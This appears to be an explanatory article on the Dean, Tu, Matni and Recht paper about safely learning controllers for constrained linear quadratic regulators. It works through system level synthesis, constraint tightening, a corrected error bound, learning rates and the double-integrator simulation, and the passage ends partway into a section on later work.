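# "Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator" by Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht

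## What problem does the paper address?

*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* is a control theory paper by Sarah Dean, Stephen Tu, Nikolai Matni and Benjamin Recht, all then at the University of California, Berkeley. They posted it in September 2018 and presented it at the 2019 American Control Conference. The paper gives a way to run experiments on a linear system when the engineer has only a rough model of it, and guarantees that the system stays within fixed limits during the experiments. It also bounds how much worse the controller designed from the resulting data can perform than the best linear controller one could design if the system's dynamics were known. The bound shrinks as the experiment gets longer.

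*Research Statement* by Matni places the paper in a line of work that began with the unconstrained version of the same control problem. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded that work through its Assured Autonomy programme.

### A linear system with limits

A controller measures the state of a system, applies an input, and does so again at the next time step. Take a vehicle on a straight track. Its state consists of two numbers, position and speed, and the input is the change of speed that the engine or the brakes produce in one step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, then

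position(k+1) = position(k) + 0.1 × speed(k) + w1(k)

speed(k+1) = speed(k) + u(k) + w2(k)

where w1 and w2 are disturbances such as gusts of wind. Every linear system has the same form in matrix notation:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes how the input affects it. For the vehicle, A has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1). Dean and colleagues use this system, called a double integrator, as their test case. They require both state variables to stay between −8 and 8 and the input to stay between −4 and 4. The disturbance can reach 0.1 in each coordinate.

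The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of steering such a system at the least average cost, where the cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a quadratic function of the state x and the input u. The designer chooses the matrices Q and R. In the simplest case, the cost is position squared plus speed squared plus input squared. When A and B are known, the classical solution is to multiply the current state by a fixed matrix K and apply the result as the input.

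A quadratic cost discourages large deviations without forbidding them. For example, the cost rises smoothly from 64 at position 8 to 81 at position 9, even if the track has a wall at 8. Constrained LQR therefore adds hard limits on state and input, written as linear inequalities that must hold at every step. Dean (2021), in her doctoral thesis *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, gives two reasons for these limits: they keep the system out of unsafe regions, and they keep the controller from demanding more than the machinery can deliver. With these limits, the simple formula for the best controller no longer applies.

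Because of the limits, the controller must also look ahead. Suppose the vehicle is at position 7.5 with speed 4. Full braking takes the speed to zero after one step, but the vehicle still moves 0.4 during that step. Disturbances can also add 0.1 to the position in each of the next two steps and leave the vehicle with a little speed. In the worst case, the vehicle is at 8.11 after two steps, which is outside the limits. No controller could have guaranteed that the vehicle would stay within the limits, even though it started there.

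### Why learning and safety conflict

An engineer who knows A and B can plan for such cases. An engineer who doesn't has to estimate them by experiment, usually with least squares. The engineer records the states and inputs of a run, then chooses the matrices that best predict each state from the previous state and input. This works only if the inputs vary enough.

For example, suppose the next speed is a × speed + b × input, with a and b unknown, and a controller always brakes with an input of −0.5 × speed. The next speed is then (a − 0.5b) × speed. This factor is 0.5 both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, so the two systems produce the same data however long the controller runs. To separate a from b, the input must include a part that the current speed does not determine, usually random noise, which engineers call excitation.

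Stronger noise improves the estimates faster, but it also moves the vehicle more and brings the state closer to its limits. Very cautious inputs don't solve this problem either, as Tanaskovic, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) point out in *Adaptive model predictive control with exploring property for constrained linear systems*. A controller that minimises the worst-case error over a large set of possible models applies only tiny inputs. These carry little information, so the set shrinks slowly and the inputs remain tiny.

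Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht had already solved the learning problem without constraints, together with Horia Mania, in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017). They proposed fitting a rough model by least squares, bounding its error, and designing a controller that stabilises every system within the bound. They proved that the controller's extra cost, relative to the optimal cost, falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of experiments. Each experiment started with the state at zero, fed the system independent Gaussian random inputs for a set number of steps, and ended with a reset. The proof used only the last step of each run, so that the data points were independent of one another. Resets also kept the state of an unstable system from growing indefinitely.

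This recipe fails when the state and input must stay within limits. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so it eventually exceeds any limit on the input, and between resets nothing keeps the state within its limits. Suppose the vehicle starts at rest in the middle of the track and its input is white noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 27 steps, less than three seconds, the standard deviation of its position is about 8, so in roughly three runs out of ten the vehicle is past one of its limits at that moment.

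Dean and colleagues still use noise, but they bound its size and add it to the control input from a controller that already keeps the system within its limits. They design that controller with system level synthesis and learn from a single run without resets.

### What the authors assume

The controller observes the full state at every step without measurement error. The disturbances have zero mean, are independent across steps, and never exceed a known size in any coordinate.

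Dean and her co-authors need a bound on the disturbance because they want safety to mean that the limits hold for every disturbance sequence within that bound. A Gaussian disturbance eventually exceeds any given value, so no controller can guarantee that the state stays within its limits forever. For this reason, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026), which considers Gaussian disturbances, instead uses chance constraints, which require each limit to hold at each step with at least a stated probability. Dean and her co-authors considered chance constraints but decided against them because they are hard to enforce directly over an infinite horizon.

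The most demanding assumption is that, before the experiment begins, the engineer has initial estimates of A and B and a correct bound on the error of each. If the true matrices lie outside these bounds, the guarantee no longer holds. The estimates may be coarse. In the vehicle example, the authors set both bounds to 0.1, in a norm under which the errors can shift any coordinate of the predicted next state by at most 0.1 times the largest state coordinate plus 0.1 times the input. When that coordinate is 8 and the input is 4, a one-step prediction can be off by as much as 1.2, twelve times the largest disturbance. However, the errors must be small enough for the design method to find a controller that is safe for every system within the bounds, and the authors assume that this is so at the start.

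Dean and colleagues state that without prior knowledge, safety "in any form would be impossible". Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues explain why in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023), a later paper that Tu co-wrote. Wherever the system starts, some conceivable dynamics would quickly carry it out of the safe region. Suppose a system has one state variable, with a limit of 8, that is multiplied at each step by an unknown factor a. If it starts at zero with no input, a disturbance of 0.1 moves the state to 0.1, and if a is 100, the next state is around 10. An input cannot be relied on to correct this, because its effect may have any size and either sign. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore count a starting point as safe only if every system that fits both the prior knowledge and the data so far would stay in the region. Each new observation rules out some systems, so the set of safe starting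 points can only grow.

### The benchmark

The authors compare their learned controller with the one they would design if they knew A and B. From a fixed starting state, this benchmark has the lowest average cost among all linear controllers that stabilise the true system and keep the state and input within the limits for every allowed disturbance sequence. "Linear" means that the input is a linear function of the present and past states.

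The restriction to linear controllers makes the problem tractable, but it also makes the benchmark somewhat easier to match. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) mentions piecewise-affine controllers, which arise in predictive control and apply different linear rules in different regions of the state space. Such a controller might achieve a lower cost than the benchmark.

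The cost is an average over random disturbances, whereas the safety limits must hold even in the worst case. Consider a system in which the next state is half the present one plus a disturbance drawn uniformly from the range −0.1 to 0.1. The standard deviation of the state settles at about 0.067, but if every disturbance equals 0.1, the state approaches 0.2. The average quadratic cost depends on the standard deviation, while a limit has to leave room for the state to approach 0.2. The authors take this combination of average cost and worst-case limits from the literature on predictive control. Because the average cost depends on the disturbance only through its mean and variance, they need not specify its distribution any further.

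The paper measures cost as the square root of the long-run average quadratic cost, scaled by the size of the disturbance, so a controller 10% worse on this measure has a 21% higher average quadratic cost. The comparison covers only the final controller. It excludes costs during the experiment, when the controller in use does not improve.

### What earlier methods offered

Engineers had handled limits for decades with model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller plans a sequence of inputs over a finite horizon, applies the first one, and then plans again. Robust versions respect the limits despite disturbances and model error. To extend this guarantee beyond the horizon, they use invariant sets, which are regions where a suitable controller can keep the state indefinitely. But traditional robust MPC does not usually learn the dynamics, and the versions that do had weaker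 guarantees for performance than for safety.

*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses two models. It checks the limits against a fixed model with a known error bound and computes the cost with a second model that statistical methods keep updating, so a bad update could worsen performance but could not cause a violation. The paper proves that, with enough excitation, the inputs converge to those of an MPC controller that uses the true dynamics as the amount of data goes to infinity. The adaptive scheme of Tanaskovic and colleagues keeps the set of all models that agree with the measurements and enforces the limits for all of them, but it requires a system that is already stable. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that the MPC literature has typically guaranteed constraint satisfaction and asymptotic performance without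 bounding the extra cost over a finite time.

Most work on safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control policy by trial and error, addressed general dynamical systems and gave up statistical guarantees to do so. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a filter that can be added to any learning controller for a linear system. The filter checks each proposed input and changes it as little as necessary to keep the system within its limits. Dean et al. note that such filters have worked well empirically, but that nobody had shown that the altered inputs still excite the system enough to learn at a known rate.

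The closest precursor is *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, by Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues at Google (2017). They wanted to learn how a data centre's cooling system responds without letting the air get too warm. They started with one input already known to be safe, such as running the fans and the water flow very high. They then chose a ball of inputs around it, as large as they could make it while ensuring that any sequence of inputs from the ball would keep the temperature within its limit.

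To test a ball of models, Dean et al. searched for the combination of model and inputs that would violate the limit most. The search is non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the worst. They used gradient ascent with random restarts, which may miss a violation. They also derived a formula that errs on the safe side, but found it too loose to be very useful. The guarantee covers runs of finite length, which were 20 steps of 30 seconds in their experiments. Those experiments tested only whether the expected temperature stayed below the limit.

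Dean and colleagues say they improve on two points, the finite horizon and the non-convex search. Their design problem is convex, so a solver can reliably find its global optimum, and any controller that satisfies its constraints is safe for an unlimited time. They write that, to their knowledge, their algorithm is the first to guarantee both that the system stays within its limits and that the noise is sufficient for a statistical guarantee on learning. They also describe their bound on the amount of data needed for a given performance as the first of its kind for constrained systems. Both claims are their own, but Hutchinson and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, cite no older paper for finite-time guarantees in this setting.

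## How does the method keep the system within its limits while it learns?

Dean and colleagues use the same procedure to design two controllers. The first runs during the experiment and has to work despite coarse estimates and added noise. The second replaces it once the data have produced better estimates.

### Choosing responses instead of a gain

Searching directly for the best matrix K, known as the gain, in the rule u = Kx is awkward because the effect of an old disturbance on the present state depends on powers of A + BK. Suppose a system has a single state variable and A = B = 1. A disturbance of 1 leads to an input of K at the next step and K(1 + K) at the step after. If the size of this second input must not exceed 0.2, gains of −1 and −0.2 are both acceptable, since they give sizes of 0 and 0.16. The gain halfway between them, −0.6, gives 0.24 and breaks the limit. The set of acceptable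 gains is therefore non-convex, meaning that it contains two points but not everything between them.

Engineers in predictive control often avoided this difficulty by fixing K in advance and optimising only a correction to the input, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) recount in *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis*. Dean and her co-authors instead use system level synthesis (SLS). Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *System Level Synthesis*, describe this framework as a shift from designing the controller to designing the entire closed loop. The engineer directly chooses how the state and input respond to each past disturbance:

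x(k) = Φx(1) w(k−1) + Φx(2) w(k−2) + …

u(k) = Φu(1) w(k−1) + Φu(2) w(k−2) + …

The matrices Φx and Φu are the system responses. The starting state enters the sums as if it were a disturbance just before the first step. The engineer cannot choose the responses freely, because the dynamics link them:

Φx(1) = I

Φx(k+1) = A Φx(k) + B Φu(k)

The first equation holds because a disturbance enters the next state unchanged, and the second because the disturbance's effect then follows the same dynamics as the state. Anderson and colleagues prove that, over a finite horizon, every linear controller produces responses that satisfy these equations, and any responses that satisfy them are produced by the linear controller K = ΦuΦx⁻¹. Over an infinite horizon, the responses must also be stable.

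In the example, a gain of −1 gives the input responses −1, 0, 0 and so on, while a gain of −0.2 gives −0.2, −0.16, −0.128 and so on. The second term of their average is −0.08, well within the limit of 0.2. The average also satisfies the equations above, but no fixed gain produces it, and the corresponding controller uses past states as well as the present one. The equations and the sums for x and u are linear in the responses, so any mixture of two acceptable designs is acceptable, and the problem is convex.

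Other methods share this advantage. The older Youla parameterisation optimises over the response from sensors to actuators, and in 2006 Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski used a change of variables similar to SLS for finite-horizon problems. Dean therefore thinks the main benefit of SLS is how clearly it shows the effect of an error in the model.

### The worst disturbance

The system responses allow a single calculation to cover the infinitely many disturbance sequences within the bound. Suppose the position of a vehicle depends on two past disturbances as w1 − 0.3 × w2, and neither can exceed 0.1 in size. The position is largest when w1 is 0.1 and w2 is −0.1, which gives 0.13. In general, the furthest the disturbances can push the system in any direction is the bound on their size times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

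For instance, if a controller halves the state at each step, the state's responses to a disturbance of size 1 are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. These add up to 2, so disturbances of up to 0.1 can push the state to 0.2. This calculation is exact and gives one inequality for each limit at each time step. The starting state adds a known amount to each inequality.

Because the disturbances are independent and have zero mean, the average cost depends on the squares of the same responses, weighted by Q and R. So if A and B were known, the engineer could write the whole constrained LQR problem as a convex problem, though one with infinitely many unknowns.

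### The effect of a wrong model

The engineer knows only estimates of A and B, written Â and B̂, and must design the responses for those. Let ΔA and ΔB be the differences between the true matrices and the estimates. The true system then obeys

x(k+1) = Â x(k) + B̂ u(k) + v(k)

v(k) = w(k) + ΔA x(k) + ΔB u(k)

These are the equations of the estimated system with v in place of w, so the true system behaves exactly like the designed one, but under a different and possibly larger disturbance.

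To bound v, the engineer needs a number τ such that the error term ΔA x + ΔB u is never larger than τ times the largest v so far. Such a number exists because x and u are sums of responses to earlier values of v. Suppose the system starts at zero, and let σ be the bound on the real disturbance w. The largest v is then at most σ plus τ times the largest v. If τ is below 1, v therefore never exceeds σ/(1 − τ), which is τσ/(1 − τ) more than σ.

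Dean and her co-authors reserve room for this extra part, a step known as constraint tightening. For each limit and each time step k, they require that

start + σ × S(k) + τ/(1 − τ) × max(σ, |x0|) × S(k+1) ≤ limit

Here "start" is the designed effect of the starting state, S(k) is the sum of the absolute values of the first k responses in the direction of the limit, and |x0| is the largest coordinate of the starting state. The requirement for the input has the same form. A second parameter, γ, is used in the same way to bound the cost. The cost on the true system is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the cost computed for the estimated system, and the design problem minimises this upper bound.

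Theorem 2.2 of the paper guarantees safety. Any solution of the tightened problem, with γ and τ each at least 0 and less than 1, gives a controller that stabilises the true system and keeps its state and input within the limits. The engineer doesn't need to know which system within the error bounds is the true one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can rule out safe controllers. Dean and her co-authors accept this because optimising against the exact worst case over all systems within the error bounds is computationally intractable, even without limits on state and input.

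In an example with one state variable x, the next state is ax + bu + w, where u is the control input and w is a disturbance of size at most 0.1. The estimates are a = 1 and b = 1, and each may be off by up to 0.1. On the estimated system, the controller u = −x cancels the state in one step, so only the latest disturbance remains and the state never exceeds 0.1. But if the true values are a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, the next state is 1.1x − 0.9x + w = 0.2x + w. Repeated disturbances of 0.1 then take the state from zero to 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, and it approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125.

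The formula gives the same answer. The first state response is 1, the first input response is −1, and all later responses are zero. The errors in a and b therefore each contribute up to 0.1 to τ. With τ = 0.2, the bound is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125.

### A missing factor in the 2019 version

This agreement depends on adding the two errors. Inequality (2.4) in the July 2019 version of the paper mistakenly bounds the combined error by the norm of a matrix that stacks the state and input terms. In the norm used for the limits, the size of that matrix is the larger of the sizes of its two parts rather than their sum. In the example, this gives τ = 0.1 and a predicted reach of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. A limit of 0.12 would therefore pass the check, but the true system could exceed it at the third step.

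Dean's thesis corrects this by multiplying the norm of the stack by 2, both in Proposition 3.3.2 and in the design problem. The factor is needed because the effects of the errors in A and B can add up to twice the larger one. For the norm that governs the cost, the corresponding factor is √2, which the 2019 version already includes.

The factor of 2 is exact when the two parts are equal, as with u = −x, and conservative otherwise. With the gentler controller u = −0.5x, the state responses add up to 2 and the input responses to 1, so the two parts are 0.2 and 0.1. Adding them instead of using the factor of 2 would give a tighter bound, and the problem would still be convex.

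| Controller | Actual worst case | Larger part only (2019) | Twice the larger part (thesis) | Sum of both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| u = −0.5x | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.286 |

The repair changes a constant in one constraint, and Dean adjusts the constants in the later performance theorem to match. The rest of the argument for Theorem 2.2 stays the same.

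### A problem that a computer can solve

The effect of a disturbance usually fades without reaching zero, so the list of responses is infinite. Dean and her co-authors keep only the first L responses, with L = 15 in their simulation, and represent what remains with a matrix V. For example, if a = b = 1 and u = −0.5x, the first five state responses are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and V is 0.03125.

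The method treats V as one more model error and adds its size to the bounds that τ and γ must cover. Requiring V to be zero would force the effect of each disturbance to disappear within L steps. This is possible for a controllable system if L is large enough, but it restricts the design more than necessary. Dean shows that the loss from truncating the responses falls exponentially as L grows.

Truncation also makes the number of constraints finite. The tightened inequality no longer changes from step L onwards, so one inequality per limit covers all later times. The result is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem in which some constraints require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The engineer solves it for fixed γ and τ and then searches over both between 0 and 1.

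The engineer doesn't have to compute an invariant set, as they would in robust MPC, because the existence of a solution implies that the starting state belongs to one.

The program may also have no solution, either because the sufficient condition is too strict or because no safe controller exists. The vehicle from the previous section, whose position changes by 0.1 times its speed at each step, shows how the second case can arise. Even if the engineer's estimates are exactly right, allowing for errors of 0.1 means allowing for a system in which speed has no effect on position. Disturbances of 0.1 would push that vehicle past the limit of 8 in 81 steps, and no input could stop it. With error bounds this wide, the problem can be solved only if the estimates err in a favourable direction. Dean and her co-authors drew their estimates at random around the true system.

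### Making room for excitation

During the experiment, the engineer adds the bounded noise, written η, to the output of the safe controller. The noise reaches the state through B, so the system responds as if the disturbance were w + Bη. The engineer therefore makes two changes to the design problem:

- The bound on the disturbance grows by the largest possible size of Bη. Since B is unknown, the engineer uses the size of the estimate plus its error bound.
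- The limits on the input shrink by the largest possible noise, because the controller may demand its largest input at the moment when the noise is also at its largest.

In the one-variable example, if noise of up to 0.05 is added to the input, the disturbance bound rises from 0.1 to 0.155, because b may be as large as 1.1. Dividing this by 0.8 gives a bound of 0.194 on the state. The controller's own output has the same bound, so the total input, including the noise, is at most 0.244.

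These bounds are not overly loose. If the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 1.1, the state is multiplied by −0.2 at each step, and disturbances and noise that alternate in sign drive its magnitude towards 0.194.

The same calculation shows how much noise the engineer can add to the input. If the state and the input each have a limit of 0.25, the noise can reach about 0.053. The state limit alone would allow 0.091, but the feedback and the noise together must also stay within the input limit. In the vehicle simulation, the noise goes up to 0.5, so the controller can use at most 3.5 of the input limit of 4.

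After the experiment, the engineer solves the design problem again with the new estimates and without noise. If the errors in the one-variable example have fallen to 0.01 each, then τ is 0.02 and the state stays within about 0.102. The new error bounds are statistical and hold only with high probability, so the same is true of the second controller's safety guarantee. The guarantee during the experiment depends only on the engineer's prior bounds.

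### Comparison with the usual treatment of model error

Work on robust MPC commonly treats model error as an additional disturbance. It uses the same quantity, v = w + ΔA x + ΔB u, but bounds x and u by their limits instead of by the system responses. In the vehicle example, this adds the prediction error of up to 1.2 to the disturbance of 0.1, so the engineer designs a controller that respects the limits for any disturbance up to 1.3. This is sound because if the limits hold now, v is at most 1.3, so the controller also keeps the system within them at the next step.

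The method's weakness is that wide limits make the problem harder. In the one-variable example, with u = −x and limits of 0.125 on both state and input, the model error adds 0.025 to the predicted reach, bringing it to 0.125, and the controller passes. If the input limit is raised to 4, the predicted reach becomes 0.1 + 0.0125 + 0.4 = 0.5125, and the same controller fails the test for the state, although the system behaves as before. Dean and her co-authors call such behaviour counterintuitive.

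The paper's tightening depends on the starting state but not on the limits. If the one-variable system starts at 1, the paper's bound on the state is 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.35 at every later step. The state is actually at most 0.3 after one step and 0.16 after two.

An appendix to the paper shows which method reserves less room. For the vehicle starting at zero, the system-response method reserves less if τ is below about 0.92. If the largest coordinate of the starting state is 5, τ must be below about 0.19. With errors of 0.1, no controller for the vehicle can bring τ below 0.19, because the input affects the position only after a delay. The first two responses of the position alone add up to about 2, which contributes about 0.2 to τ.

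Dean and colleagues suggest using this comparison to choose the better method for each problem. In their simulation, when the starting state was far from zero, they first ran a separate 20-step controller to bring it closer. Dean reports that Chen and colleagues later reduced the dependence on the starting state, but their approach requires searching over one more parameter.

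## What does the paper prove, and what did its simulation show?

During the experiment, the state and input are guaranteed to stay within their limits at every step if the true matrices lie within the engineer's initial error bounds and the design problem has a solution. This guarantee is deterministic. It holds for every sequence of disturbances and noise within the assumed bounds, including very unlikely ones, such as a thousand full-size pushes in the same direction.

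When the engineer fits new estimates by least squares, the disturbances can resemble the effect of different dynamics and push the estimates further from the truth than the stated error bound. The theorems bound the probability of this by δ, which the engineer chooses. The controller designed from the new estimates is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the error bound would be correct at least 95% of the time if the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times. Each controller designed from a correct bound would keep the vehicle within its limits forever. In the remaining cases the vehicle may still stay within its limits, but this isn't guaranteed. The 5% therefore refers to whole experiments, not to the share of steps in which the vehicle may cross a limit.

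Calling the method "safe with high probability" understates the guarantee during the experiment, when the engineer knows least about the system. It also wrongly suggests that the later controller runs a new risk of breaking a limit at every step. The chance constraints that Hutchinson and colleagues use do allow such a risk. A system with a 1% chance of breaking a limit at each step breaks it ten times in 1,000 steps on average.

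The phrase better fits algorithms that keep learning while they control the system, such as those in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* and *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025). With Dean and colleagues' method, an engineer who will not accept even a small δ can keep the first controller and switch off the noise. That controller probably performs less well, but its safety still depends only on the initial error bounds.

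### How fast the estimates improve

Theorem 4.1 bounds the errors in both estimated matrices after a single run of T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the larger error is at most a constant times

(σw Cu / ση) × √((n + d)/T) × √log(…)

Here σw and ση are the standard deviations of the disturbance and the added noise, n is the number of state variables, and d is the number of inputs. Cu measures how strongly the controller's input reacts to disturbances during the experiment. The logarithm changes slowly with 1/δ and several properties of the system. The run must also exceed a minimum length that grows with n + d.

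Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times the data or twice the noise. In the one-variable system from the previous section, with a = b = 1 and disturbances of up to 0.1, limits of 0.25 on state and input left room for noise of up to about 0.053. If the noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 and the disturbance is uniform too, σw/ση is 2, and standard least-squares theory gives a typical error in b of about 2/√T. That is 0.1 after 400 steps, 0.05 after 1,600 and 0.01 after 40,000. Noise of up to 0.1 would halve these errors, but it is more than the limits allow.

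The theorem's bound on estimation error grows with Cu, which suggests that a system with larger transients, and so a larger Cu, is harder to estimate. A controller that reacts strongly ties the input closely to the state, which makes it harder to separate the effects of A and B. Dean et al. read the theorem as showing the opposite, that such a system is easier to estimate.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the data points of a single run depend on one another. The authors can no longer avoid this with resets, so they use a theorem from *Learning Without Mixing* (2018), by Max Simchowitz, Tu, Recht and others. The theorem requires that, whatever has happened so far, the combined vector of state and input has, in each direction, at least a fixed chance of being clearly different from zero. If it stayed near zero in some direction, the data would contain little information about how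 the system responds in that direction.

Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht had previously verified this condition for Gaussian disturbances and noise. This paper adds a proof for bounded disturbances and noise, which safety requires. The proof covers any zero-mean noise with independent coordinates whose fourth moment is not too large compared with the square of its variance. For uniform noise the ratio is 1.8, and the proof gives a chance of at least 1/(192 × 1.8), or about 0.3%. The real chance is far higher, but any lower bound that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer is enough. The rest of the earlier proof then applies.

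### What the learned controller costs

Theorem 3.1 turns model error into extra cost. In the corrected form that Dean gives in her thesis, the relative extra cost of the learned controller is at most

4√2 × (1 + M) × ζ + M

ζ combines the model error with the system responses of the best controller for the true system. If both matrices have the same error bound, ζ is that bound times the largest amplification of a disturbance by those responses at any frequency. The model therefore needs to be more accurate if some disturbances still grow large under the best controller.

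The theorem applies only if ζ is at most 1/(4√2), or about 0.18. At that value, the bound on the extra cost is 100% even when M is zero. In the one-variable example, the cost is state squared plus input squared, and the limits are 0.25. The best controller is then about u = −0.62x, and ζ is 1.9 times the model error. With errors of 0.01, the extra cost is therefore at most 11% if M is zero.

The proof needs M, the robustness cost gap, to compare the learned controller with the best controller for the true system. The design method minimises an upper bound on the true cost, so the learned controller's bound is no higher than that of any other controller that passes the same test. The best controller for the true system may go right up to the limits and so fail the test, which leaves room for model error.

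They therefore compare it with a more cautious controller, the best one for the true system under tighter limits. They tighten the limits once to allow for the difference between the true and estimated systems, and again to allow for the margin built into the test. Certain norms of the cautious controller's responses also must not exceed those of the best controller's responses. M is the cautious controller's relative extra cost over the best controller.

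If the best controller fits inside the tightened limits, M is zero. In the example with limits of 0.25, disturbances can push the state to 0.162 under the best controller. With the constants in the thesis, M is then zero for model errors of up to about 0.043.

Now let both limits be 0.125. The best controller no longer cancels the state at a fixed rate. Its state responses are 1, 0.25 and then zero, so the worst disturbances push the state to exactly 0.125. Any tightening rules this controller out, and M is positive for every model error above zero:

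| Model error in a and b | M with limits of 0.125 |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% |
| above about 0.029 | no controller meets the tightened limits |

Here M falls roughly in proportion to the error. The paper does not prove this rate in general, and Dean writes that the gap is hard to characterise analytically.

The first version of the paper, from September 2018, did not use M. Its theorem instead required the model error, multiplied by a measure of the best controller's responses, to be at most a tenth of that controller's margin to its limits. A controller that touches a limit has no margin, so the theorem gave no cost bound for it unless the model was perfect. The later version covers this case, but its bound may shrink at an unknown rate.

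Corollary 4.2 combines the two theorems. For a long enough run, the relative extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(σw Cu / ση) × √((n + d)/T) × (1 + M) × H × √log(…) + M

H is the greatest amplification by the best controller's responses, and M is the gap for the model errors that Theorem 4.1 allows after T steps. If the best controller keeps some distance from its limits, M reaches zero after a finite time, and from then on the extra cost falls like one over the square root of T. The paper is commonly summarized by this rate, but the rate holds only in that case, because M remains in the bound for every T if the best controller touches a limit.

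Even that rate may be slower than necessary. Dean notes that without constraints, a controller designed as if the estimated model were exact has an extra cost proportional to the square of the model error once the error is small. She knew of no comparable analysis for systems with safety constraints.

### Error bounds in practice

An engineer cannot calculate these bounds in advance, because they depend on properties of the unknown true system. The bounds do show what makes a system hard to learn, such as being able to use only weak noise, or large responses under the best controller. But the engineer needs a number for the model error before designing the second controller.

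Dean and her co-authors suggest using the bootstrap to bound the error in the fitted model. The engineer simulates many runs of the fitted model, fits a new model to each, and measures how far each new model is from the fitted one. A high percentile of these distances serves as the error bound. They say this generally gives tighter bounds than formulas based on the data, one of which they derived in their earlier paper.

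The bootstrap weakens the guarantee. Theorem 4.1 proves that an error bound the engineer cannot compute holds with probability 1 − δ. The bootstrap gives a bound the engineer can compute, but with finite data it holds with only approximately the intended probability. The second controller's safety is therefore also guaranteed with only approximately that probability. The safety guarantee during the experiment doesn't change.

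Dean tested the bootstrap in 100 repetitions on a system with three state variables and no constraints. The bootstrap overestimated the model errors, and the resulting controllers performed modestly worse than controllers designed with the true errors. She also tested a controller designed without accounting for model error. With data from 60 runs, it stabilised the system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions, and the engineer had no warning of the failures. The robust method does provide a warning, because its design problem has no solution when the error bounds are too large.

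### The vehicle simulation

The paper's simulation with constraints uses the double integrator, the vehicle with state limits of 8 and input limits of 4. The initial estimates of both matrices have errors of 0.1. The disturbances are uniform and reach 0.1. During learning, the controller adds uniform noise of up to 0.5.

The paper's trajectories start from several states and stay within the limits. With errors of 0.001 and no added noise, the vehicle can also start closer to its limits.

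Over 400 trials, the estimation errors fell as the data grew. The paper's plot covers roughly 1,000 to 100,000 data points, with errors on the order of 0.01 to 0.001. This is compatible with Theorem 4.1, which predicts a tenfold drop in error for a hundredfold increase in data. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this simulation, because it assumes for simplicity that the noise is no larger than the disturbance, and here the noise is five times as large.

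The authors also varied the state limits, starting the vehicle at zero, and computed the largest noise for which the design problem still had a solution. Tighter limits allowed less noise, and so slower learning, but smaller model errors allowed more noise at the same limits. An engineer could therefore start with little noise and add more as the model improves, though the paper doesn't analyse such a scheme.

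Dean reports that the gap M is close to zero for model errors of 0.03 and below, but that no controller meets the tightened limits for errors of 0.05 and above. She concludes that the gap may matter mostly as a condition for the cost bound to apply, and less as an extra cost.

A short calculation explains the transition. Suppose a disturbance moves the vehicle by 1. Each step adds only a tenth of the speed to the position, so the speeds in the following steps must add up to −10 to bring the vehicle back. If a disturbance instead changes the speed by 1, the vehicle must reverse to undo the distance it has covered, so the sizes of its speeds add up to at least 2. For any stabilising controller, the sizes of the speed responses to these two disturbances therefore add up to at least 12.

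The 2019 version of the theorem requires the model error times this sum to be below 1/2, so the error must be below 1/24, or about 0.042. This threshold is between the two reported values. The corrected theorem in the thesis requires the product to be at most 1/4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.021. The reported value of 0.03 therefore seems to depend on the older constants, and the corrected guarantee would need a more accurate model.

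Learning was still possible with errors of 0.1 because the controller for the experiment has to be safe but need not be close to optimal, and its limits are tightened only once. The design also uses the estimated system, whereas M concerns the true one. As the previous section showed, the design would have failed if the estimates had been exactly right, so the random estimates must have described a vehicle that was easier to control than the real one.

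The simulation leaves the paper's main cost result largely untested. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the cost of the controllers learned under constraints, or a run in which the engineer computes error bounds from the data and then redesigns the controller. The simulated system has only two state variables and one input, so it doesn't show how the data requirement or the computing time grows with size. The state limits are 80 times the largest disturbance and the input limits 40 times, so the example provides little evidence about systems whose best controller works at its limits, where M matters most. The simulated vehicle is also exactly linear and its state is known without error, so the results don't show how well the method works on a real machine that departs from these assumptions.

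## What are the method's limits, and which has later work removed?

Dean ends her thesis chapter on the method by asking whether it could be less cautious, how much performance is lost by using only linear controllers, whether the controller could improve while it learns, and whether any of the approach extends to nonlinear control. Later papers have answered some of these questions, mostly under assumptions of their own.

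### Using the structure of the model error

The only information the method uses about the errors in A and B is a bound on their size. Dean suggests that tighter bounds could come from using the fact that the errors are the same at every step, and from using what engineers often know about their structure, such as which entries must be zero.

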